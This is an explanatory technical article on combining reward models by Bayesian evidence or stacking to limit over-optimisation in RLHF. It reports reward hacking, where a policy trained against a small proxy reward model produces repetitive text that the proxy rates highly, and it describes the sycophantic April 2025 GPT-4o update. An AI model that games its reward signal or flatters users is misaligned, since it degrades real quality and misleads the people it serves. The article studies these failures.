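# Weighting reward models by Bayesian evidence as a guard against over-optimisation

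## Reward models, over-optimisation and Bayesian evidence

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers need one because most writing tasks, unlike chess, have no built-in measure of success. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore describes text generation as a decision problem with a missing reward function, which developers have to build from human data. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model (called the "policy") is then trained to produce responses that score highly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) still counts this as a standard method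 for subjective tasks, but describes its best-known defect, which is that training against the reward model improves responses at first and eventually makes them worse.

One partial remedy for over-optimisation is to train several reward models and combine their scores using weights. At least one textbook on language models suggests setting the weights by Bayesian model averaging, an established statistical method. Judging whether this method suits the task requires understanding how a reward model produces its scores, how optimisation goes wrong, and what the Bayesian weights measure.

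### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Each item of training data consists of a prompt x, two responses a and b, and a label recording which of the two an annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise the total log-probability of the annotators' choices. This total is the sum of log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other.

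Because only differences between scores enter the formula, the data do not determine where zero lies. Adding any number C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves the differences, and therefore the fit, unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model, which only has to rank responses to the same prompt, but it can change the ranking when several models are combined. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. B has the higher average (2 against 1) and the higher minimum (1 against 0). If 5 is added to both of the second model's scores, its fit stays the same and B still has the higher average (4.5 against 3.5), but A now has the higher minimum (2 against 1). *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combined reward models, identifies this problem for minima and medians, and addresses it with a small extra training term that pulls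 the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, so noisy labels determine the scale of the scores. Labels without noise may not, because a network that already ranks every training pair correctly can always improve its fit slightly by widening the gaps between scores. Two reward models can therefore produce the same rankings but differ in the spread of their scores. When their scores are averaged, the model with the wider spread has more influence than its nominal weight.

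### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy's parameters alone. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure on the reward model. Researchers measure that pressure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected responses and the original policy, meaning the average log-ratio of a response's probability after selection to its probability before. For best-of-n the usual formula is

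KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n draws, the density is n·u^(n−1), which puts more weight on high values of u. The log-ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best response is −1/n, so the average log-ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

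Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best of n responses applies log n − (n − 1)/n nats of pressure, which is about 8.4 nats for n = 12,500. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that restricting a policy to a subset of its responses applies pressure equal to minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so 8.4 nats is equivalent to accepting only the top response in about 4,600. Pressure grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples.

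The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69) however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. This is a fair assumption for long responses, since a response of a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The formula can be very inaccurate for one-word answers.

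Reinforcement learning applies more pressure, by changing the policy itself. Its usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy it started from, and β sets the price of each nat of drift. The exact solution makes π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Errors in the score therefore enter exponentially. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, the response's relative odds rise by a factor of about 7 at β = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

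### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when pushing the learned score higher makes the true quality fall. Observing this directly would require people to judge large numbers of responses at every level of optimisation pressure, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a design that most later experiments have copied. They replaced the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed. Since scores have no natural zero, they shifted each model's scores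 so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the proxies' scores, because training on noiseless labels had distorted the proxies' confidence.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it held in a new run up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a differently shaped curve and used far more KL for the same improvement, so KL can be used to compare optimisation pressure within one method but not between methods. Penalising KL during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, although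 Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls rather than levels off. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both with normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, in proportion to their variances. The expected gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, by half as much if the variances are equal. A fall requires other errors, such as noise with a much heavier tail, or types of response that the training data never covered and that the proxy systematically overrates. The type of error matters because averaging reward models removes independent noise well but does nothing about an error that every model makes.

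Yang and colleagues give an example of such an error. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then ran reinforcement learning against the proxy for a long time. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the resulting policy produced a string of repetitions about ensuring integrity and "quality and quality and quality". The proxy scored the response at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. During training, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps. This divergence is more informative than the gap between the two final scores, which has no meaning in itself because they are on different scales. In separate best-of-n experiments, the gold score of the single proxy also began to fall at high KL.

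More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best attainable gain grows like the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Raising K beyond roughly log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Taken at face value, the theory implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the attainable gain by only 1.4. The measured peaks fit the predicted shape closely. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain log M fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiments are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact law. Under either law, developers who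 want a more reliable reward have a reason to look beyond collecting more labels.

The gold-reward design is limited because the gold model is itself only a reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers deliberately make it much larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences exceed what a finite network can capture. It is still a single, consistent scorer, whereas annotators disagree with one another and with themselves. OpenAI also notes that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about.

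### Ensembles, priors and the evidence

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines, most simply as a weighted average:

r(x,y) = w₁r₁(x,y) + … + w_K r_K(x,y), with weights that add up to one.

The K members of an ensemble may start from different base models, train on different data, or differ only in the random seed that sets their initial parameters and the order of the data. Experiments since 2023 have found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it.

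The Bayesian approach to the weights begins one level down, with the parameters of a single model. A prior is a probability distribution over the parameters that represents what is plausible before seeing data. For neural networks it is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for every parameter, so that a large λ, called the prior precision, confines the parameters to small values. Given comparisons D, Bayes' rule yields the posterior, the distribution over parameters after seeing the data:

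p(θ | D, M) ∝ p(D | θ, M) · p(θ | M).

For a reward model, p(D | θ, M) is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the annotators' choices. The constant that the ∝ sign hides is the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) · p(θ | M) dθ.

The evidence is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over all the parameter settings its prior allows, including those that fit poorly.

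A small example shows how evidence differs from ordinary fit. Suppose two models predict whether annotators prefer the longer of two responses. In the first, length is irrelevant, so the longer response wins with probability one half. In the second, it wins with an unknown probability q, and every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. Annotators choose the longer response in 7 comparisons out of 10. With its best setting, q = 0.7, the second model fits these choices 2.3 times as well as the first. But the first model's evidence is higher, at 1/1,024 against 1/1,320, because the second model's evidence is an average over all values of q, many of which predict the data poorly. If annotators instead choose the longer response in 70 comparisons out of 100, the second model's evidence is about 427 times the first's.

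Bayesian model averaging applies Bayes' rule once more, this time to the models themselves. In the notation of Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, adapted to comparisons D, each model's posterior probability is

p(M_k | D) = p(D | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(D | M_j) p(M_j),

and the averaged distribution for any quantity of interest Δ is

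p(Δ | D) = Σ_k p(Δ | M_k, D) · p(M_k | D).

If all the models start out equally probable, the p(M_k) cancel and the weights, now called evidence weights, are proportional to the evidence. In the example they are 0.56 and 0.44 after ten comparisons, and 0.002 and 0.998 after a hundred.

When these formulas are applied to reward models, the evidence belongs to a model in the statistician's sense, an architecture together with a prior, rather than to one trained network. Reward models that differ only in their random seed share the same evidence integral, so their exact evidence weights would be equal. The weights can differ only between reward models that differ in some other way, such as size, base model or prior.

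The other concerns whether to average probabilities or scores. The comparisons test probabilities of preference, so the theory most directly supports a weighted average of probabilities. Optimisation needs a score, however, and averaging scores can give a different answer. Suppose three equally weighted reward models give score differences between a and b of +5, −2 and −2. The average difference is +0.33, which puts a ahead. The corresponding probabilities that a is better are 0.99, 0.12 and 0.12, and they average 0.41, which puts b ahead. In this example, the one very confident model outweighs the other two only when scores are averaged.

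### When the true model is not on the list

Statisticians call a problem M-closed when one of the candidate models generated the data, though nobody knows which one. It is M-open when the true process is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. It is M-complete when the analyst could specify the true model but finds the candidates more convenient. Bayesian model averaging is designed for the M-closed case, where each model's weight is the probability that it is the true one. If the priors are also right, the averaged prediction is the best available.

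In the M-open case, every p(M_k | D) is the probability of a model known to be false, yet these probabilities still concentrate as data accumulate. In the limit described by Yao and colleagues, all the weight goes to the model closest to the true process in KL divergence. (This divergence is between predicted and actual data, and does not measure the optimisation pressure on a policy.) Datasets of the usual size are large enough to come close to this limit. If one reward model predicts each label worse than another by an average of a thousandth of a nat, the difference over the 90,000 training comparisons of Gao, Schulman and Hilton is 90 nats. Before priors are included, that gives a ratio of about 10³⁹ to 1, so averaging the two models is effectively the same as choosing the better predictor.

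Reward models for human preferences almost certainly belong to the M-open case. No network on the list describes how a crowd of annotators reaches its judgements, and the Bradley-Terry formula is itself a simplification, whichever network supplies the scores. The gold-reward experiments have the same problem by design, because the gold model is too large for the proxies to reproduce. Where its labels are noiseless, no Bradley-Terry model with finite scores could have generated them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, treats the exploitation of reward models as decision-making under misspecification, which means reasoning with models that leave out the true process.

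The choice of weights also affects deployed models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the usual pre-release evaluations had generally looked good. The parallel with an ensemble is loose, because OpenAI's signals measured different things, whereas an ensemble's members are usually rival estimates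 of the same thing. But in both cases developers who combine several reward models have to decide what should set the weights.

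## The case for weighting reward models by their evidence

In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) note that a reward model that captured the true objective perfectly would prevent over-optimisation, but is extremely difficult to build. They therefore recommend combining several imperfect ones, most simply through a weighted sum of their scores. They mention Bayesian model averaging in a single clause, alongside a "fusion network" that learns how to merge the predictions. They do not describe how to compute the weights for a reward model, and they report no experiment.

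No published experiment appears to have optimised a policy against reward models weighted by their evidence. Yang and colleagues fitted a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak) to each reward model in an ensemble. The same calculation can be used to estimate the evidence, but they averaged the models with equal weights and used the approximation only to lower the scores of responses the models were uncertain about.

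*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this idea. It uses process reward models, which score a partly finished solution by the probability that continuing it will lead to a correct answer. The ensemble consists of several small output layers, or heads, on one shared network of 8 billion parameters. For each partial solution in a held-out fifth of the data, a head gets more weight the better it predicts how many of the sampled continuations succeeded. Another small network is trained to predict these weights for new problems, and a further adjustment then shifts weight towards the heads that give lower scores.

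Choosing the best of 16 responses by this combined score averaged 56.5% accuracy on four benchmarks of reasoning about images, compared with 55.0% for a single standard process reward model. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones and kept the second adjustment, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points on all four benchmarks. This supports Bayesian weights only slightly, because repeated training runs varied by about as much. The support is also indirect, because the weights measure how well heads with fixed parameters predict held-out labels, whereas the evidence averages over all the parameters that a prior allows. Best-of-16 also applies only about 1.8 nats of optimisation pressure, compared with up to 8.4 in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

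The case for evidence weights therefore rests mostly on theory, and on results with other kinds of model.

### What correct weights would achieve

Suppose that one of the candidate models does describe the annotators, that its score is the true reward, and that all the priors are right. Given the comparisons D, the expected true reward of a response y to a prompt x is then

r̄(x,y) = Σ_k w_k · E[r_k(x,y) | D, M_k],

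where w_k is the evidence weight of model k, and the expectation averages that model's score over the posterior for its parameters.

Under these assumptions, optimising against r̄ cannot cause over-optimisation on average, because r̄ is the expected true reward of every response, including the one that scores highest. A response with an r̄ of 4 has an expected true reward of 4, whether it was chosen from 10 responses or 10,000. An ordinary reward model lacks this property. If half the variance of its scores is noise, as in the earlier example, and the average score is zero, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of only 2, and the gap widens as optimisation finds higher scores. The Bayesian estimate for that response is 2, because the posterior already accounts for the noise.

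The weights matter most when a response exploits an error in one model. Suppose models A and B both give a sensible response 4 points, while a string of repetitions gets 1 point from A and 9 from B. With equal weights, the repetitions average 5 points and beat the sensible response. With evidence weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, they average 2.6 and lose. The weighting only helps if the model that overrates the repetitions also has less evidence.

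Real annotators do not satisfy these assumptions, but the argument is still a reason someone might weight reward models by their posterior probabilities, rather than by just any numbers that favour the models that look better.

### The penalty for flexibility

A second argument is that the evidence penalises flexibility that the data do not call for. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give a rough formula for a posterior concentrated around its peak θ̂:

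p(D | M) ≈ p(D | θ̂, M) × (width of the posterior / width of the prior).

The ratio of the two widths is called the Occam factor. It is small when only a narrow part of a model's wide range of possible parameters fits the data.

The earlier example involved annotators who may or may not prefer longer responses. If the longer response wins 7 of 10 comparisons, the model with an adjustable probability q fits better than its rival, but its Occam factor of 0.34 more than cancels that advantage. If the longer response wins 70 of 100, the Occam factor falls to 0.11, but the model fits about 3,700 times as well as its rival, which easily outweighs the penalty.

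Weighting reward models by their evidence could help guard against over-optimisation because ordinary training never favours a constraint. A network that is free to reward length can always match one that ignores length, and will usually fit the training labels slightly better by picking up chance patterns. A policy can then exploit that freedom by writing longer responses. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the evidence can favour the more constrained model, and that with enough data it converges on the true constraint if one exists. In their example, the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, with some noise added. Maximum likelihood always picks the largest dimension available, while the evidence recovers the true one.

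However, weighting by evidence protects only against flexibility in the reward model that the annotators' choices do not support. If annotators prefer longer responses, the evidence will favour a reward model that rewards length.

### Evidence as a running test of prediction

The chain rule of probability gives another way to read the evidence. For N comparisons,

p(D | M) = p(D₁ | M) · p(D₂ | D₁, M) · … · p(D_N | D₁, …, D_(N−1), M).

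Each factor is the probability the model gives to the next comparison after learning from all the previous ones, so the log evidence is the model's total score for predicting each comparison in turn.

In the length example, suppose the seven wins for the longer response come first. The model with an unknown q gives the first win a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 7/8, as it learns that longer responses tend to win. These probabilities multiply to 1/8. The model then gives the three losses low probabilities of 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11. Its evidence is the product of all ten probabilities, 1/1,320. A different order would change the individual probabilities but not their product.

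Developers can use the evidence to score a reward model on its own training data without rewarding memorisation, because the model predicts each comparison before learning from it. They can therefore train on every comparison they have and still compare models, which helps when each label takes a person's time. However, early predictions, made when the model has learned very little, count as much as late ones. Lotfi and colleagues consider this a serious weakness when the aim is to judge trained networks.

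The chain rule has also led to ways of estimating the evidence with less compute. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, connected the evidence to a notion of training speed and derived estimators that need only the losses sampled during training.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, add an argument from classical statistics. A model with a fixed prior assigns a definite probability to every possible dataset, with no parameters left to adjust. Choosing between two such models is a basic hypothesis test. The ratio of the probabilities they assign to the observed data is the most powerful statistic for this test, meaning that no other test detects the alternative more often at the same rate of false alarms. Like the argument from correct weights, this assumes that one of the two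 models generated the data.

### Results with other kinds of model

Bayesian evidence has its strongest practical record with Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions rather than on the parameters of a network. Users have to choose the settings of a "kernel", which determines how similar the function's values should be at neighbouring inputs. Lotfi and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the evidence, describe maximising it as the standard way to choose these settings and say that it works much better than cross-validation.

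Lecture slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* model rewards by combining a Gaussian-process prior on the reward function with the Bradley-Terry formula. This combination has no exact solution, so the slides use the Laplace approximation.

For neural networks, the best support comes from Immer and colleagues. They trained around 40 image classifiers on each of three datasets, estimated each network's evidence from the training data alone, and compared the ranking by evidence with the ranking by test accuracy. The rank correlation was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and 69% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Immer and colleagues suggest that the evidence did worse on FashionMNIST because it often ranked a much smaller network above a slightly more accurate one.

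They also used the evidence to set the strength of the priors during training. A convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 77.4% using a prior chosen by cross-validation. The method took about twice as long as a single training run, while cross-validation needs a separate run for each setting.

These results make the proposal more plausible, but an ensemble of reward models is a harder case. The CIFAR networks ranged from 2 to 64 in width and from 1 to 110 layers in depth, so many of the differences in quality were large. Developers are unlikely to put very bad reward models in an ensemble, and ranking several good ones is harder. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, whereas a policy moves away from the responses annotators saw as it is optimised. Finally, Immer and colleagues used the evidence to select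 networks and tune their priors, but did not test it as weights for averaging.

### Computing the evidence of a reward model

The evidence is an integral over every parameter of the network, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. A practical estimate needs fewer parameters and an approximation to the integral. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called Laplace-LoRA that provides both. Yang's group later applied it to reward models.

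LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large network by training relatively few parameters. It leaves each large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, the correction has only 65,536, or one 256th as many. Applied to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Laplace-LoRA has roughly 6 million trainable parameters. The usual Gaussian prior, with precision λ, is centred on zero, where the correction vanishes, so it encodes the assumption that the original network needs little change.

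The developer first fine-tunes the reward model to find the parameters θ* that maximise the log-likelihood of the annotators' choices minus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters.

The next step is to measure how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from θ* in each direction. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, a standard approximation to this curvature is

H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) g_i g_iᵀ,

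where p_i is the predicted probability that the first response in pair i wins, and g_i is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A pair that the model considers a toss-up has a factor of 0.25, and a pair it calls at 99% has a factor of about 0.01. Confident predictions therefore add little curvature.

Replacing the posterior by a Gaussian with this curvature turns the integral into a formula. With m for the number of trainable parameters and I for the identity matrix,

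log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | θ*, M) − (λ/2)‖θ*‖² + (m/2) log λ − ½ log|H + λI|.

The first term measures the fit, and the second penalises distance from the centre of the prior. The last two terms add up to the logarithm of an Occam factor, −½ Σ_i log(1 + h_i/λ), where h₁, …, h_m are the eigenvalues of H, meaning the curvatures along its principal directions. A direction in which the data are 99 times as informative as the prior lowers the log evidence by ½ log 100, or 2.3 nats. A direction about which the data give no information has zero curvature and adds no penalty, so a network can have millions of parameters without being penalised for most of them.

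H is far too large to store, since for 6 million parameters it would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues instead treat each layer separately and represent its curvature as a combination of two much smaller matrices, which they compress further. This uses 1–5% more memory, and they estimate that it takes about 1% more time if the calculation runs once, after training. The general-purpose library laplace-torch also computes a log marginal likelihood and supports LoRA-style fine-tuning, and its reward modelling example uses a Bradley-Terry model.

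The value of λ has to come from somewhere, and Yang and colleagues choose it by maximising the same formula on the training data.

Turning log evidences into weights takes one more step. Suppose that three reward models, fitted to the same 90,000 comparisons, have the following made-up values:

| Reward model | Log evidence | Gap to the best | exp(gap) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −52,310.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.800 |
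| B | −52,311.8 | −1.4 | 0.247 | 0.197 |
| C | −52,316.0 | −5.6 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Subtracting the highest log evidence from each model's log evidence before exponentiating avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. Each model's weight is its exponential divided by the sum of all three. Model A gets four times the weight of model B because its log evidence is 1.4 nats higher, or about 0.000016 nats per comparison.

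Such small differences are a problem for an approximate method. Immer and colleagues used two versions of the Laplace approximation for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and got log evidences of −0.967 and −1.359 per training image, a gap of about 19,600 nats over the 50,000 training images. Some of the gap may be real, because each version also tuned the priors in its own way, but the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 80.5% and 80.2%. Both versions gave higher evidence to the ResNet, a more accurate type of network, so either was good enough for that comparison. Weighting requires much more precision, since an error of one nat changes the ratio between two weights by a factor of 2.7. Using the same approximation for every reward model should cancel part of the error, but the rest may still be too large.

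The formula also assumes that θ* is the peak of the posterior for the chosen λ. Laplace-LoRA sets λ after ordinary fine-tuning, so the trained parameters may not be exactly at that peak. Immer and colleagues avoid most of this problem by alternately updating the parameters and the priors during training.

### Which reward models can have different weights

Bayesian methods can average over different models or over the parameters of one model. Evidence weights are used to average over different models, and all the reward models must be evaluated on the same comparisons. Their base networks can have different vocabularies, because the evidence is the probability a model assigns to the annotators' choices, not to the text of the responses.

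Averaging over the parameters of one model does not need evidence weights. A developer draws many settings of the parameters from the posterior and gives each the same weight, since the more probable settings are already drawn more often. Yang and colleagues did this in their 2023 experiments with Laplace-LoRA. On a small set of common-sense questions, fine-tuned Llama 2 had an average gap of 31 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Laplace-LoRA reduced the gap to 2 points and left the accuracy almost unchanged.

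Later work makes that achievement look less distinctive. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian fine-tuning methods and found that temperature scaling was often competitive on the kind of benchmark Yang and colleagues had used. Temperature scaling rescales a model's confidence by one number fitted to held-out data. In any case, better-calibrated predictions from a single model do not show that weighting different models by their evidence would work.

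Reward models that differ only in their random seed have the same evidence, so averaging them is the second kind of average. Samplawski and colleagues describe such networks as, in principle, samples from the same posterior.

The Laplace formula usually gives a different number for each seed, because the posterior of a neural network has many peaks and training from different seeds ends near different ones. The formula measures the volume under a single peak, while the true evidence is the volume under the whole surface. If training from random seeds really does sample the posterior, large peaks already turn up more often, so weighting each network by the volume under its own peak would count their size twice. Evidence weighting therefore has no benefit for the ensembles in Yang and colleagues' reward-model experiments, whose members differed only in their initial LoRA parameters and the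 order of the data.

Evidence values computed on different datasets are not comparable. Each is the probability of a particular set of choices, and a larger set is less probable because it contains more choices. At 0.6 nats per comparison, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons has a log evidence of about −6,000, and an equally good model trained on 20,000 has about −12,000. Dividing by the number of comparisons does not solve the problem, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. A model fitted to pairs on which annotators nearly always agree would look better than an equally good model fitted to difficult pairs.

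This rules out several of the ensembles that Xiao and Zhu suggest, such as reward models trained on different subsets of the data or on different sources, or one model for factual accuracy and another for completeness. The accuracy and completeness models describe different judgements, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is probably true. Xiao and Zhu also mention using existing language models as judges. Evidence weights could work there if each judge gave probabilities for the same set of comparisons. Since such a judge has no newly fitted parameters to average over, its evidence would be the probability it gave to the annotators' choices.

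For reward models trained on different data, the nearest substitute for comparing evidence is to treat each model's training as part of its prior and compute the probability it gives to a new, common set of comparisons. This is a legitimate Bayesian quantity, but it requires held-out data, which loses an advantage of using the evidence.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging scores

Even with the weights settled, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging scores can change which of two responses wins. With three responses, averaging probabilities, as Bayesian model averaging usually does, can also leave a developer with preferences that no reward function could produce. Suppose that three reward models have equal evidence and give these scores to three responses:

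| Reward model | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Models 1 and 3 score a 4 points above b, which gives a probability of 0.98 that a is better. Model 2 scores a 8 points below b, which gives a probability of 0.0003. The average is 0.65. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.65 that b is better than c, and 0.65 that c is better than a. No single reward function can reproduce these preferences, because it would have to score a above b, b above c, and c above a. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with consistent preferences produce an inconsistent majority.

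Averaging the scores always gives the single number per response that optimisation needs, and in this example all three responses tie at 4. The formula for r̄ justifies averaging if scores measure true reward, so that a lead of 8 points represents twice as much extra reward as a lead of 4. Comparisons alone cannot establish this, because they show only how often one response beats another. Qiao and colleagues did not have to choose, because a process reward is already a probability for a single response, and a weighted average of such probabilities can be used as a reward.

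Another possibility is to reward the policy with the average probability of beating a fixed reference response. No reward model can then add more than its own weight to the total, however extreme its scores. But the ranking can depend on the reference. In the example, a comes first if the reference is b, b comes first if it is c, and c comes first if it is a.

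## The case for weighting by held-out prediction

Developers who combine several reward models optimise against the combination, so they have reason to choose the weights that make it predict best. Yao and colleagues recommend this whenever none of the candidate models is true. They use stacking, which picks the weights whose mixture best predicts held-out data. Statisticians had used stacking since the 1990s, mainly to combine point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to probability distributions.

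### Scoring the mixture

Let p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) be the probability that model k gives to data point i after learning from all the others. The stacking weights maximise

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1.

An older alternative, pseudo-Bayesian model averaging (pseudo-BMA), uses the same held-out probabilities but scores each model separately:

w_k ∝ exp(Σ_i log p(y_i | y_−i, M_k)).

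The two methods can give very different weights when models make complementary errors. Suppose that two reward models predict 100 held-out comparisons. In 60 of them the responses differ in accuracy, and model A gives the annotators' choice a probability of 0.9, while model B gives it 0.5. In the other 40 the responses differ in tone, and A gives the annotators' choice 0.4, while B gives it 0.8. If A has weight w, the log score of the mixture is

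60 log(0.5 + 0.4w) + 40 log(0.8 − 0.4w),

which peaks at w = 0.7.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | −43.0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | −50.5 |
| Pseudo-BMA | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | −43.0 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | −41.8 |
| Stacking | 0.7 | 0.3 | −41.1 |

A predicts better overall, so pseudo-BMA gives it nearly all the weight, although B is much better on tone. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, A's lead would grow from 7.5 nats to 754 and B's weight would be practically zero, but the stacking weights would still be 0.7 and 0.3. Equal weights, which don't use the held-out data, come close to stacking here.

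Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, points out that every method that exponentiates separate scores tends to concentrate weight on one model, as Bayesian model averaging does. Replacing the evidence with held-out predictions is therefore not enough to keep several models in use. Yao and colleagues soften pseudo-BMA's model weights by repeatedly giving the data points random weights, recalculating the model weights each time and averaging the results. They found that this worked better than pseudo-BMA and Bayesian model averaging when no candidate model was true, but still worse than stacking.

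### Two simulations

In one of their simulations, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. The models have no parameters to fit, so pseudo-BMA and Bayesian model averaging give them identical weights. Any difference between those weights and the stacking weights arises because stacking scores the models jointly.

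The model with mean 3 predicts better than the one with mean 4 by an average of 0.1 nats per observation. After 200 observations, the typical Bayesian odds in its favour are about 500 million to 1. With plenty of data, stacking instead gives the two models weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. This mixture predicts about 0.01 nats per observation worse than the true distribution, compared with 0.08 for the model with mean 3 alone. Yao and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times with samples of 3 to 200 observations, and stacking had the higher average log score except in extremely small samples.

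They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more copies of the model with mean 4. If the sample mean is exactly 3.4, one copy gets a Bayesian weight of 0.18, but five copies together get 0.53. The Bayesian predictions got worse as they added copies, while the stacked predictions stayed the same apart from numerical fluctuations. This matters for reward models because an ensemble can easily contain near-copies, such as networks fine-tuned from the same base model.

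The other simulation was a regression in which 15 variables each had a weak effect on the outcome and together explained four-fifths of its variance. Yao and colleagues first gave each of 15 models a single variable, so every model was wrong. They compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, using 200 test points and 100 repetitions. Stacking predicted best overall, even in small samples. Bayesian model averaging did better than selecting one model, but lost this advantage as its weights concentrated on a single model.

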